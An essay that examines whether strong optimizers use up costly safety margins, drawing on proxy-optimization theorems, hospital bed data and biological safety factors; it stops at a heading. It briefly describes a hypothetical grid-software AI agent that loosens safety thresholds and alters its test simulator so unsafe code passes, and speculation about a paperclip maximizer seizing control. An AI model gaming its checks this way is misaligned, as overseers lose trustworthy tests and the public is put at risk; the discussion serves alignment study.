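# Natural selection compared with engineered and learned optimization: does biology show that optimizers keep safety margins?

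## Safety margins, optimizers and the argument from biology

A safety margin, or margin for short, is capacity, stock, time or duplication beyond what normal operation needs, and keeping it uses resources. Lifeboats on a cruise ship, a second kidney and a bank's cash reserve are all margins. Writers on evolution, economics and artificial intelligence disagree about what happens to margins under strong optimization, when a process keeps finding ways to score higher on a given measure. One view is that a capable optimizer removes any spare capacity that does not improve its score. Living bodies seem to contradict this view, since natural selection has acted on life for billions of years and animals still have spare capacity.

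Hospitals, for example, need spare beds because emergency admissions fluctuate. A hospital with exactly enough beds for an average day would have to turn patients away on many others. The unfilled beds are the margin, and they cost money in wages, space and equipment. *Health Care Staffing Shortages and Potential National Hospital Bed Shortage* (Leuchter, Delarmente and colleagues, 2025) measured this margin for the United States. From 2009 to 2019, the country had an average of about 802,000 staffed beds and 512,000 patients in them on a given day. In the year from May 2023, the figures were 674,000 and 508,000. The average number of unfilled beds fell from 290,000 to 167,000, and occupancy rose from 63.9% to 75.3%. An engineer might describe this as a fall in the safety factor (capacity divided by load) from about 1.57 to 1.33, relative to the normal load.

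Researchers disagree about how low the margin can safely go. Leuchter and colleagues treat 85% occupancy as a national shortage, and they project that an ageing population could bring adult beds to that level by about 2032 if nothing else changes. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* cites reports that mortality starts to rise when occupancy exceeds 92.5%. Leuchter and colleagues leave open why beds were lost, but suggest tight labour markets and hospital closures as possible causes.

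Suppose a hospital's managers keep whichever arrangements raise the annual surplus and drop the rest. Surplus is then the objective, even if the hospital's mission statement names something else. An objective here is the quantity that a process of search or selection in fact pushes up, whether or not anyone chose it. The managers' routine of trying, comparing and keeping arrangements is an optimizer. A pandemic is a tail event, meaning a rare event with very large losses. In every year without one, keeping beds empty only lowers the surplus.

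Writers on AI define "optimizer" differently. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues reserve the word for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't qualify, because the designer did the searching. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) is much broader and counts any physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A tree and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley both qualify. Natural selection has no explicitly represented objective, so comparing it with firms and machine learning requires a definition closer to Flint's, one that includes any process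 in which search or selection increases some quantity.

### How selection, competition and training work

Natural selection acts on populations whose members differ in heritable ways. Types that leave more surviving offspring make up a larger share of the next generation, and the differences compound. Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010) describes the simplest case, in which asexual organisms produce copies of themselves and the fittest line grows exponentially and crowds out the others. If one type leaves 101 offspring for every 100 that its rival leaves, the ratio between them grows by 1% each generation, or about 21,000-fold over 1,000 generations. Sex breaks up successful combinations of genes, but single genes still spread or dwindle. Selection pushes up fitness, the expected contribution of a heritable type to later generations through both survival and reproduction. It does so without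 foresight, and nobody chose fitness as the quantity to increase.

Competition affects both firms and the practices inside them. A firm with higher costs than its rivals loses customers or investors, shrinks and may close. Practices can also spread without any firm closing, because managers plan and copy what works elsewhere. *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, separates two layers of this process. Inside a company, each worker might gain by loafing and each executive by playing office politics. Competition between companies favours those whose rules for promotion and dismissal keep such behaviour in check. It raises the profit that owners, lenders and investors can see. In *The Security Value of Inefficiency* (Schneier on Security, 2020), the security technologist Bruce Schneier writes that investors have become very good at noticing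 excess in a system and turning redundant assets into money. His examples of what they and the market have eliminated include overcapacity in health care.

Gradient-based training acts on the parameters of a model, the numbers (often billions of them) that fix how it turns inputs into outputs. A loss function scores the model's errors. The training algorithm works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, moves every parameter a little that way, and repeats. Flint gives a version with a single parameter. To find the square root of two, take the loss

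L(x) = (x² − 2)², with slope 4x(x² − 2).

At the first guess, x = 1, the loss is 1 and the slope is −4. With a step size of 0.001, the update raises x by 0.004 to 1.004, and the loss falls to about 0.984. After roughly a thousand such steps, x has settled at 1.41421. Training lowers the loss or, equivalently, raises a score. In reinforcement learning, where a model acts and receives rewards, the score is usually expected reward, which is the average reward over the situations that can arise, each weighted by its probability.

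Learned optimization here means this adjustment of parameters. The trained model may or may not optimize anything itself when it runs. An image classifier makes few errors because training removed them, and it generally does no searching of its own. A model that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best one is itself an optimizer, and its objective can differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer, and "learned optimization" in their title refers to the optimization it performs.

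### The claim that optimizers use up margins

Versions of the worry about margins have circulated for years. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* quotes Alexander's story about coffee plantations that discover a pesticide which raises yields but makes customers sick. The customers don't know, and the government has not yet caught up. What sells now differs slightly from what serves customers, and the growers sacrifice their customers' interests where the two conflict. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) offers a financial case. It attributes the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 at least partly to people who assumed that defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated, and then optimized hard against that faulty model. This reduced the risk they had quantified but may have increased the true risk.

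Stated generally, and under a label coined here, the margin-consumption thesis runs:

A capable optimizer uses up every safety margin that takes resources to maintain, unless losing the margin would lower the objective's value, either because the objective explicitly includes the margin or because it includes something that depends on the margin.

If hospital managers are judged only on this year's surplus, beds kept for a pandemic are unprotected. A heavy fine for falling below a minimum number of beds would protect them. So would an objective that counted patients' deaths over fifty years, provided the managers expected a pandemic in that time. The thesis is therefore consistent with an optimizer keeping a lot of spare capacity, and a precise test requires deciding in advance which margins count as protected.

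Slate Star Codex describes an imaginary biological case that fits the thesis exactly. Once in an eon, a solar flare strikes a distant planet and kills every animal without a magnetic shield. A shield makes an animal use 1% more energy, so between flares the unshielded animals outcompete the shielded ones. When the flare comes, almost the whole population dies, and the few surviving shielded mutants must rebuild it. If there are too few of them, the species goes extinct. An overseer concerned for the species would have shielded every animal, for a trivial increase in energy use. Real organisms seem to have done better than this without an overseer.

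### The argument from biology

In *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience* (2021), the computer scientist Moshe Vardi contrasts human designs with living things. Efficiency, in his terms, requires the best possible adaptation to an existing environment, while resilience is the ability to adapt to large or sudden changes in it. His examples of efficiency without resilience include the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software relied on data from a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the software wrongly registered a stall and put the aircraft into a dive, which led to two crashes. He also cites the Texas power grid, which lacked weatherproofing common in much of the rest of the country. When a winter storm struck in February 2021, cold and blackouts killed nearly 200 people.

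Vardi draws his evidence from nature from *Sex as an Algorithm* (2016), by Adi Livnat and Christos Papadimitriou. Simulated annealing, a search method in computer science, makes small changes to a candidate solution and sometimes accepts a worse one in order to find a better one later. It generally outperforms genetic algorithms, which mimic sexual reproduction by mixing the features of many candidates, yet almost all animals reproduce sexually. The proposed explanation is that sex favours genes that work well with many different genes, which makes a species more adaptable when its surroundings change. Vardi infers that nature put resilience ahead of efficiency for long-term survival. In his lecture slides, *Lessons from COVID-19* (2022), he reframes this as a preference for long-term over short-term optimization.

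This is indirect evidence about safety margins, because a gene that combines well with many others is not spare capacity. The phrase "for the sake of long-term survival" also still needs a mechanism, since a species' distant future does not affect which of its members breed this year. Alexander told the story of the solar flare to illustrate this mistake.

Nassim Taleb, who writes on risk and probability, addresses the question more directly in *Beware those Black Swans* (2010). He notes that people have two eyes, two lungs and two kidneys, each with more capacity than they ordinarily need. He compares the extra capacity to insurance, with the energy spent on maintaining idle parts as the premium. An economist, he suggests, would find carrying two kidneys inefficient and might prefer that people sell their own and share a central one. Taleb argues that such "naive optimisation" would kill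 a person at the first accident. The accidents that concern him most are Black Swans, which are tail events that lie outside regular expectations and that people invent explanations for afterwards.

In *Hormesis Is Redundancy* (2012), Taleb went further and claimed that bodies prepare for harms worse than any they have met. He gave the examples of bones, which grow denser under stress than the stress required, and of poison, where a small dose of, say, fifteen milligrams prepares the body for twenty or more. He contrasted this with the Fukushima nuclear plant, which its engineers had built to withstand the worst past event. The biological examples support extrapolation from one dose to a somewhat larger one, but not preparation for new types of danger. Taleb admitted that he could not tell whether Darwinian fitness involves any extrapolation or only adaptation to the current environment.

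Neither Vardi nor Taleb sets the argument out in steps. With their material it goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection is a powerful optimizer.
2. It favours efficiency, so it tends to remove structures that cost more than they return.
3. Organisms nevertheless keep costly margins after very long selection.
4. Therefore powerful optimizers need not consume margins.

The first premise is appealing because of what selection has produced, including human intelligence. The second goes back to Charles Darwin, whose *On the Origin of Species*, in the edition at Darwin Online, describes natural selection as "continually trying to economise in every part of the organisation". He reasoned that an individual benefits from not wasting nourishment on a useless structure. If changed conditions make a part less useful, selection will favour any reduction in it, however slight. The third premise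 comes from paired organs, and physiologists have since supported it with measured safety factors.

Vardi and Taleb both use biology to criticize engineers and economists, which is not quite the same as arguing for this conclusion. Both think that people who optimize do remove safety margins, often with terrible results, so on firms and machines they are closer to the margin-consumption thesis than to its critics. Their examples become an objection to the thesis only with the first premise, which puts natural selection in the same class as those human optimizers.

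In *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation* (2024), the plant biologist Olivier Hamant rejects that premise. He argues that evolution is not an optimizing force and that plants are robust because they are inefficient. Photosynthesis captures less than 2% of the solar energy that reaches a plant, and Hamant finds randomness, delay and redundancy throughout plant biology. If he is right, spare kidneys are not evidence about optimizers, because no optimizer made them. But Hamant also writes that evolution selects for fitness, which is enough to give selection an objective by the definition above. The wasted sunlight shows that selection has not maximized energy capture, but it does not show how strongly selection optimizes fitness.

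A more common reply grants all three premises and denies that the lesson carries over to firms or machine learning. It appeals to three proposed differences:

- **Populations over generations.** Selection works on many lineages at once, and when some fail, others carry on. Lehman and colleagues call this pattern "diversify-and-filter". Much of machine learning, they write, follows "anticipate-and-train" instead: developers collect the problems they can foresee, train a single policy on them and release it into a world that keeps changing. They class market competition with evolution.

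- **Direct punishment of lethal events.** An organism that dies leaves no further offspring, whatever killed it and whether or not anyone could have predicted the danger. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats death and bankruptcy alike as slow "outer" losses that rest on ground truth and constrain faster, possibly misguided "inner" ones. A training loss registers only the failures that occur in training and that the loss function scores.

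- **Survival in the objective.** Fitness counts survival as well as reproduction, and evolution has no fixed time horizon beyond which consequences cease to matter. A profit target or a reward function may leave survival out. In the usual formalism of reinforcement learning, as Lehman and colleagues describe it, agents are by definition indifferent to the effects of their actions over long time horizons.

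## What the claim about optimizers says, and what would refute it

The margin-consumption thesis extends a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about variables that an objective leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only k of the n variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compared this with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, including inedible food.

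Russell wrote "often", whereas the thesis covers every margin that uses resources. He also allowed for extremes in either direction, while the thesis is only about variables that shrink. His remark doesn't explain why an optimizer would change a variable that its objective ignores. If the colour of a hospital's walls has no effect on the surplus and repainting costs money, the managers will leave the walls alone. An optimizer will change an ignored variable only if something connects it to the variables in the objective.

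### A model in which attributes compete

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the connection is a shared limit on resources. Their model has a person who wants to improve the world and a robot that does the work. L attributes describe the state of the world, and the person wants more of each. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C rises with every attribute, so once C(s) reaches 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

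The person cannot write down everything that matters, so the robot receives a proxy, a simplified objective that counts only J of the L attributes. The robot then keeps raising the proxy, by any method, towards the highest value that the constraint allows.

Theorem 1: if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process has settled, but some uncounted attribute k is still above its floor.

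1. Lower k by a small amount. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on k.
2. C falls, because it rises and falls with every attribute. This frees some room under the limit.
3. Use the room to raise a counted attribute j slightly. C is continuous, so a small enough increase stays within the limit.
4. The proxy is now higher than before, so the earlier state was not its maximum, and the process had not finished.

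Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, connects this result to Russell's remark. He describes the system as taking whatever resources supported the forgotten attribute and using them elsewhere. For a hospital, k might be beds held for a pandemic and j might be this year's financial surplus. The argument holds only if closing the beds frees money, the money can still raise the surplus, and the managers can make the exchange.

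### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is the hardest. The designers choose a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality.

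If every floor is zero and the proxy weights its two attributes equally, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each √50, or about 7.07, which leaves nothing for diversity or well-being. Total utility is then about 14.1. An even split would give all four attributes 5 each, for a total of 20.

Optimizing the proxy can raise total utility at first, with most of the later loss coming during the last small gains in the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two attributes at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, total utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls back to 17.6 by the time revenue and engagement reach about 6.8 each. From there to the end, the proxy gains only another 4%, while total utility drops by almost a fifth.

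If each attribute starts at 3, for a total of 12, the same process ends with a total of 14.1. Diversity and well-being still fall to zero, but the designers are better off than when they started. An optimizer can therefore consume everything its objective ignores without making the overall result worse. The thesis is only about whether optimizers consume what their objectives ignore, and whether this does harm is a separate question.

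### When consumption does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for maximizing any incomplete proxy to eventually push utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and reach at least that level, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns are a typical cause, because each further unit of a counted attribute is worth less to the person, until it no longer makes up for what the person loses elsewhere.

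The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this condition is too weak, because floors can prevent the harm, as they do for the designers who start from a total of 12. Neth also argues that it is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. If we rescale utility to run from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states, the robot ends up in the same place and the person dislikes it just as much, but the condition now fails.

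Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in the best possible states, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then makes things worse than they are today. The recommendation system that starts from 17.6 meets this stronger condition, because the best available total without any community well-being is 17.3.

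This criticism does not refute Theorem 1, for which Neth gives a fuller proof, but it does affect the inference from "the optimizer used up the margin" to "people are worse off". Neth also points out that these theorems describe only the long run. They give no rate, so a margin could last for decades under an optimizer that would eventually remove it. Events outside the optimizer's control might also keep it from ever reaching the end state. The NeurIPS meta-review of the original paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), recorded reviewers' related doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

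### How large a margin an optimizer keeps

Many margins earn something for the objective, and then the optimizer has a reason to keep part of them. Let m be the size of a margin, B(m) its value to the objective and c the cost of each unit, measured by what the same resources would have added to the objective elsewhere. The net contribution is

B(m) − cm, with slope B′(m) − c,

where B′(m) is the value of one more unit. While B′(m) exceeds c, adding to the margin raises the objective. When B′(m) is below c, cutting the margin does. The optimizer stops where the two are equal, or at the floor if even the first unit is worth less than it costs. This is the first-order rule: a margin stays positive only where the value of one more unit to the objective equals its cost.

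Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply a version of the rule to all attributes at once. They divide the utility gained from a little more of an attribute by the amount of the constraint it uses up, and call this ratio the attribute's sensitivity. Under their assumptions, utility is highest when the constraint binds and all the sensitivities are equal. If the ratio is calculated with the proxy instead of utility, it is always zero for an attribute the proxy omits, so optimizing the proxy means giving up that attribute whenever this allows more of one the proxy counts.

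Suppose a staffed hospital bed costs $300 a day and brings in $1,000 on each day that a patient uses it. Managers who maximize the surplus will add beds until the last one is in use on 30% of days. That bed pays for itself even though it is empty 70% of the time. A bed that only a pandemic would fill, for 60 days every 50 years, would be in use on about 0.33% of days and bring in an average of $3.30 a day. To be worth keeping, it would have to bring in about $91,000 on each day of the pandemic.

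The same managers, with the same objective, therefore keep a margin for ordinary fluctuations but eliminate the margin for rare, extreme events. Spare capacity in an optimized system is not evidence against the thesis until someone has compared its benefit with the resources it uses.

The rule assumes that margins come in small units and that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. A hospital either has a backup generator or lacks one, so its managers have to compare the generator's total value with its total cost. The rule also compares an arrangement only with slightly different ones, so an arrangement can pass even if a very different one would score higher.

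### Direct and indirect protection

A margin can contribute to an objective in two ways. If F is the objective and x₁, x₂ and so on are the other things it counts, the effect of a little more margin is

dF/dm = ∂F/∂m + Σ (∂F/∂xⱼ)(dxⱼ/dm).

The term ∂F/∂m is direct protection, which exists when the objective includes the margin. A fine for having too few beds protects beds directly, because the fine is subtracted from the surplus. The sum is indirect protection, which exists when something the objective counts depends on the margin. Kidneys are protected indirectly, because fitness contains no term for them but an animal whose kidneys fail dies and has no more offspring.

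Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example has no indirect protection, because the attributes affect one another only by competing for resources. Advertising revenue would stay the same even if the community's well-being fell to zero. On a real platform, miserable users might leave, which would reduce revenue. A system maximizing revenue would then have a reason to maintain enough well-being to keep people watching. Indirect protection preserves a margin only as far as the margin serves the objective, which can be well short of the level people want.

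The safety margin also disappears if the optimizer finds another way to get the result that the objective measures. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests for performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross safety thresholds. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. The tests should protect the margin by rejecting unsafe code, but the agent modifies the simulator so that its code passes.

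The tests protected the thresholds only while the agent had no access to the simulator. An animal's kidneys are better protected, because the animal can't leave more descendants by altering a record of its health. Indirect protection is strongest where the objective depends on the margin through a physical process that the optimizer can't bypass, and weaker where the objective depends on a measurement.

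### Objections to the general claim

The forum post *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's remark on the grounds that real optimizers are uncertain, and uncertainty should make them careful. Its example is a very intelligent machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine doesn't know all of physics, or whether some distant rival might notice its factories and destroy it. Many of its actions would also be irreversible, whereas textbook optimization lets a variable move freely between values. The post predicts that such a machine would concentrate on learning and self-preservation, and make paperclips only from resources it could safely spare.

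The machine would keep that large margin because running out of resources would mean fewer paperclips. In the first-order rule, uncertainty raises B′(m) for reserves that might be useful to the machine later, but not for a margin that matters only to someone else. The author accepts much of this, and writes that caution probably doesn't make human survival more likely, since the machine could store human DNA and then eliminate people in a way it could reverse. Commenters added that learning also takes resources, and that a cautious machine could take control of the Earth without killing anyone while it decided what to do. Uncertainty therefore changes which margins an optimizer keeps, but gives no reason to expect it to keep them all.

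Another objection is that objectives need not demand as much as possible of anything. Suppose a factory's objective is to make 15 widgets a day, neither more nor less, and it loses the square of any shortfall or excess. If v is the daily output, the expected score is

−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²,

where E[v] is average output and Var(v) its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuates. A plan that averages exactly 15 with a variance of 9 scores −9. A plan that averages 14 with a variance of 1 scores −2, so the optimizer prefers it. The output stays ordinary, and the extreme value that the optimizer seeks is an unusually low variance. To get there, it might install spare machines, stockpile parts and take control of its suppliers.

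An optimizer with this objective builds margins, so strong optimization and spare capacity are compatible. But these are again margins that the objective protects. The stockpile may come from parts that other factories were keeping in reserve, and the formula doesn't count that loss.

A third group of critics points to neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters heavily, yet most of them don't reach extreme positive or negative values. In the theoretical limit of very wide networks, with a suitable starting point, the average parameter hardly moves. This is a fair warning against treating "extreme values" as a law of all optimization. But the loss depends on the parameters, so they are not variables that the objective leaves out, and pushing a parameter further brings no benefit once it stops lowering the loss. Cutting one parameter also doesn't generally free a resource that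 training can spend on another, the way closing a hospital bed frees money.

A trained neural network does not necessarily pursue the objective it was trained on, though people often assume it does. For example, a model trained to predict text need not seek out text that is easy to predict. A safety margin can also be available to the training process but not to the trained model, or the reverse, so anyone applying the thesis to AI has to specify which of them is the optimizer.

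### How much the strength of the optimizer matters

The thesis applies only to capable optimizers, and theory supports that restriction. Marklund and colleagues study agents that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes, and find that random or simple behaviour is safe under their conditions. For example, an incompetent agent in charge of grid software would be unlikely to get a change accepted, and even less likely to cause a blackout. For a highly capable agent, they calculate how much information about the designer's wishes the objective would have to contain to avoid catastrophe. That amount grows with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed in case some prove unattainable. They suggest that for a coding agent, one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the alternatives might number in the millions or billions.

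The main version of this result assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about how good any other is. A second version relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, but the value of one cluster still gives no information about the others. Real preferences are more regular, so the enormous numbers are best taken as an illustration.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey, optimizing some proxy to some limited degree does better than acting without any information. In the recommendation example, stopping when all four attributes reached 5 would have given the best possible total, even though the proxy leaves out two of them.

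Other work on proxies also finds no simple law that more optimization means more harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the size of a proxy's errors matters, especially how common very large errors are compared with very large true values. As large errors become more common, selecting for a high proxy score becomes useless and then harmful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that today's large AI models usually fail by learning to look good under evaluation without doing what their developers wanted, which is less dramatic than total collapse at the task.

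### Including a margin at the wrong price

Putting everything that matters into the objective does not always prevent bad outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent whose objective rises with every attribute that people care about, but which may trade one attribute for another at different rates than people would. The paper proves that every point on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can increase without another decreasing, maximizes some objective of this kind, however little people like that point.

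Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. It can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. One possible objective always rises with satisfaction for a given number of meals, but is highest when the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as it can.

In the recommendation example, the result depends heavily on the form of the constraint. If the proxy gives revenue and engagement a weight of 1, and diversity and well-being a weight of 0.1, the optimizer under the sum-of-squares limit leaves diversity and well-being at about 0.7 each instead of zero. This happens because the first small amount of any attribute uses almost none of the limit. If the four attributes can instead add up to at most 20, every unit uses the same amount of the limit, and diversity and well-being drop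 to zero, as if the proxy had ignored them.

The definition of a protected margin therefore has to refer to the net effect of losing it. The loss always subtracts something from an objective that includes the margin, but it also frees resources that the optimizer can reuse. The margin is protected only if the objective is still lower after that reuse.

Cross and colleagues also examine objectives that agree with people's values almost everywhere. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which together have four possible settings. The agent agrees with people about three of them but gives its highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. In a continuous world, the same thing can happen however small the average disagreement is, because the agent's objective can have a very narrow spike at the worst possible state.

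These theorems prove that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is unnatural, and that estimating the danger would require a probability for each objective that training might produce. The restaurant example is more informative about margins than the spike, because undervaluing a reserve is an ordinary mistake, and an optimizer can turn it into the loss of the whole reserve.

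### What a counterexample would need

As stated, the thesis covers every safety margin that takes resources away from the objective, so a single real counterexample would refute it. A counterexample would be a margin of this kind that persists even though the optimizer can remove it and the margin doesn't help meet the objective, directly or indirectly.

An optimizer has a reason to remove a safety margin only if doing so would free something that could raise the objective. Spare capacity that takes no extra resources, because it is a by-product of something else the objective rewards, doesn't meet this condition. Taleb's comparison of a second kidney with an insurance premium assumes that keeping the kidney takes energy, and someone would have to measure how much.

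An optimizer is able to remove a margin if it can reach an arrangement that lacks the margin but otherwise works. A legal minimum, an explicit safety constraint or a physical limit can prevent this, and a weak optimizer may never find such an arrangement. A defender of the thesis could dismiss every counterexample by calling any optimizer that leaves a margin in place incapable. The evidence of ability should therefore come from elsewhere, such as cases where the same optimizer removed a similar margin that had stopped being useful.

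The requirement that the objective gains nothing from the margin is the hardest to establish. A margin may help only in a rare year, or through a long chain of effects, so the lack of a known benefit is weak evidence that there is none. But inferring a benefit from the margin's survival would be circular. A better test compares versions with and without the margin over the range of conditions the optimizer has actually faced, and lets the version without it use the resources it saves. If the objective is lower without the margin, the margin was protected because it raised the objective. If the objective is equal or higher, the case remains a possible counterexample.

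A safety margin counts against the claim only if it lasts a long time relative to the optimizer's speed. Theorem 1 describes a finished process, so a margin that is still shrinking is consistent with it. A count of empty hospital beds in a single year can't show whether the reserve is stable or managers are still cutting it.

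## Why natural selection pays for spare capacity

Because fitness depends on survival as well as reproduction, spare capacity can raise fitness even if the animal has slightly fewer young. Taleb's example of the second kidney would then be a protected margin rather than evidence against the margin-consumption thesis. To test this account on real bodies, biologists needed a way to measure reserves, and they borrowed one from engineering.

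### Safety factors from boilers to bones

In a 1906 lecture in New York, the physiologist Samuel Meltzer asked whether animals have factors of safety, as machines do. A magazine report of the lecture, Progress' *Factors of Safety in Mechanics in Animal Structure and in Animal Economy* (1907), gives the example of a steam boiler. Engineers allowed its steel plates a sixth of the stress that would break them and its bolts a tenth, so the safety factors were six and ten. Some called these numbers "factors of ignorance" because they covered whatever the designer could not foresee.

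*Safety factors as a 'design' principle of animal form and function* (Hicks and Wang, 2021) describes how Meltzer answered several contemporaries who believed that nature was too economical to keep any excess. He argued that the heart and the diaphragm can do far more than normal life demands, and that the body has two or three mechanisms for many of its functions. He thought that species with plenty of useful structure and energy were the best fitted to survive emergencies. Like Vardi's appeal to long-term survival, this claim needs a mechanism, but here the mechanism is easy to find. An animal with a stronger heart survives an emergency that kills its neighbour, and its offspring inherit the stronger heart.

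Biologists largely forgot the lecture. The zoologist Robert McNeill Alexander revived the idea in 1981 for bones and tendons, and from 1991 the physiologist Jared Diamond applied it to organs such as the intestine. By 2002 Diamond was calling the study of such reserves "quantitative evolutionary design". Alexander divided the load that breaks a structure by the maximal load it has to bear, whereas Diamond divided an organ's greatest working rate by its normal rate. A bone with a ratio of 3 therefore has more spare capacity than an intestine with a ratio of 3, because the intestine might use most of its capacity after a large meal.

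### Why an average is not enough

Both Alexander and Diamond drew load and capacity as two bell curves that overlap at the edges. Some days bring heavier loads than others, and some individuals have weaker bones or smaller organs. Hicks and Wang call the overlap the "failure zone", where a heavy load can meet a weak structure. If load L and capacity C both follow normal distributions and vary independently, the chance of failure is

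P(C < L) = Φ(−(μ_C − μ_L) / √(σ_C² + σ_L²)),

where μ is an average, σ is a standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the average load is 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the average capacity is 200 with a standard deviation of 30. The safety factor is 2, and the probability of failure is about 0.28%. If the standard deviation of the load doubles to 40, the safety factor is still 2, but the probability of failure rises to about 2.3%. Average capacity would have to increase to about 239 to bring it back to 0.28%. An animal in an unpredictable environment therefore needs a larger margin than one whose loads have the same average but vary less.

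Alexander (1992), in *Optimization of Skeletal Structure in Vertebrates*, restates his 1981 model of the trade-off between the burden of a stronger bone and the risk of a break. A stronger bone takes more material and energy to grow, and its weight makes every movement take more energy. He assumed that this burden is proportional to the 2/3 power of the safety factor, measured relative to the maximal load. He added the expected harm from breakage, which is the probability that the bone breaks multiplied by the harm a break would do. Selection should favour the bone for which the sum of these two terms is lowest.

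In this model, the best safety factor for a bone is high when a break does great harm, especially if maximum loads vary widely. If a break does too little harm, the best safety factor is zero, and evolution should eliminate the bone. Alexander suggests that some moas, the extinct flightless birds of New Zealand, had immensely thick leg bones because no predators threatened them. They had little need to run, so heavy legs were only a small disadvantage.

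Some failures should still occur under natural selection. Alexander cites figures showing healed fractures in about 0.5% of birds' long bones and 3% of those in Amerindian populations. The true rate of breakage is higher, because these counts exclude individuals that died of their injuries.

### How large the margins are

Diamond's review put most biological safety factors between about 1.2 and 10. Some of these factors are relative to normal loads and others to maximal loads, so the range is only a rough guide. Alexander gives 2 to 5 for long bones in strenuous activity, relative to the maximal load. *Estimating three-dimensional outflow and pressure gradients within the human eye* uses safety factors to study pressure on the optic nerve. It cites a factor of about 2 under peak loads for animals as different as a hopping rat and a charging elephant, and adds that engineering codes with a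 single safety factor usually require between 2 and 4.

The resemblance is only suggestive, because a range as wide as 1.2 to 10 would overlap with almost any set of engineered values. The reasons engineers give for raising or lowering a safety factor are more informative. The cable of a passenger lift has to hold about twelve times the weight of the full car, while the cable of a lift that carries only food needs a much smaller margin. Early studies of machine parts found factors of 4 to 40 relative to expected service loads, and *Material efficiency at the component level* attributes the large ones partly to designers' uncertainty. Aircraft designers typically use factors of only 1.3 to 1.5, measured against the working load, because extra weight increases fuel use. *The science underlying frugal innovations should not be frugal* points out that such a low factor requires rigorous design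 procedures. Engineers thus use larger margins when failure would be worse or the load is less certain, and smaller ones when carrying extra material takes a lot of energy, as Alexander's model predicts for bones.

Selection also cuts safety margins in tendons. The human Achilles tendon has a safety factor well below 1.5 relative to the stresses it routinely bears, according to Popescu and Sun (2018), in *Building the space elevator*. A thinner tendon stretches further and returns more energy at each stride, so extra thickness would make running take more energy. Loads on a tendon are also easier to predict than loads on a bone, because a tendon rarely has to carry more than its own muscle can pull. Popescu and Sun stress that cells also continually replace damaged fibres, which reduces the need for margin. They claim that biological systems generally have safety factors well below 2, which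 fits the Achilles tendon better than it fits Alexander's limb bones.

Selection can produce a high safety factor for reasons other than safety. Most tendons in mammals' legs and tails are thick enough that their muscles' strongest steady pull produces only about a tenth of the breaking stress. Alexander attributes this thickness to the need for stiffness. A thin tendon would stretch so much that the muscle would need longer, heavier fibres to move the joint, and the observed thickness is close to the one that minimizes the combined weight of muscle and tendon. For limb bones, a model that optimizes stiffness predicts peak stresses of about 70 megapascals, which is about what they experience. But that stress also corresponds to a safety factor of about three, so the measurement alone can't show whether selection favoured stiffness or safety.

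### Symmorphosis

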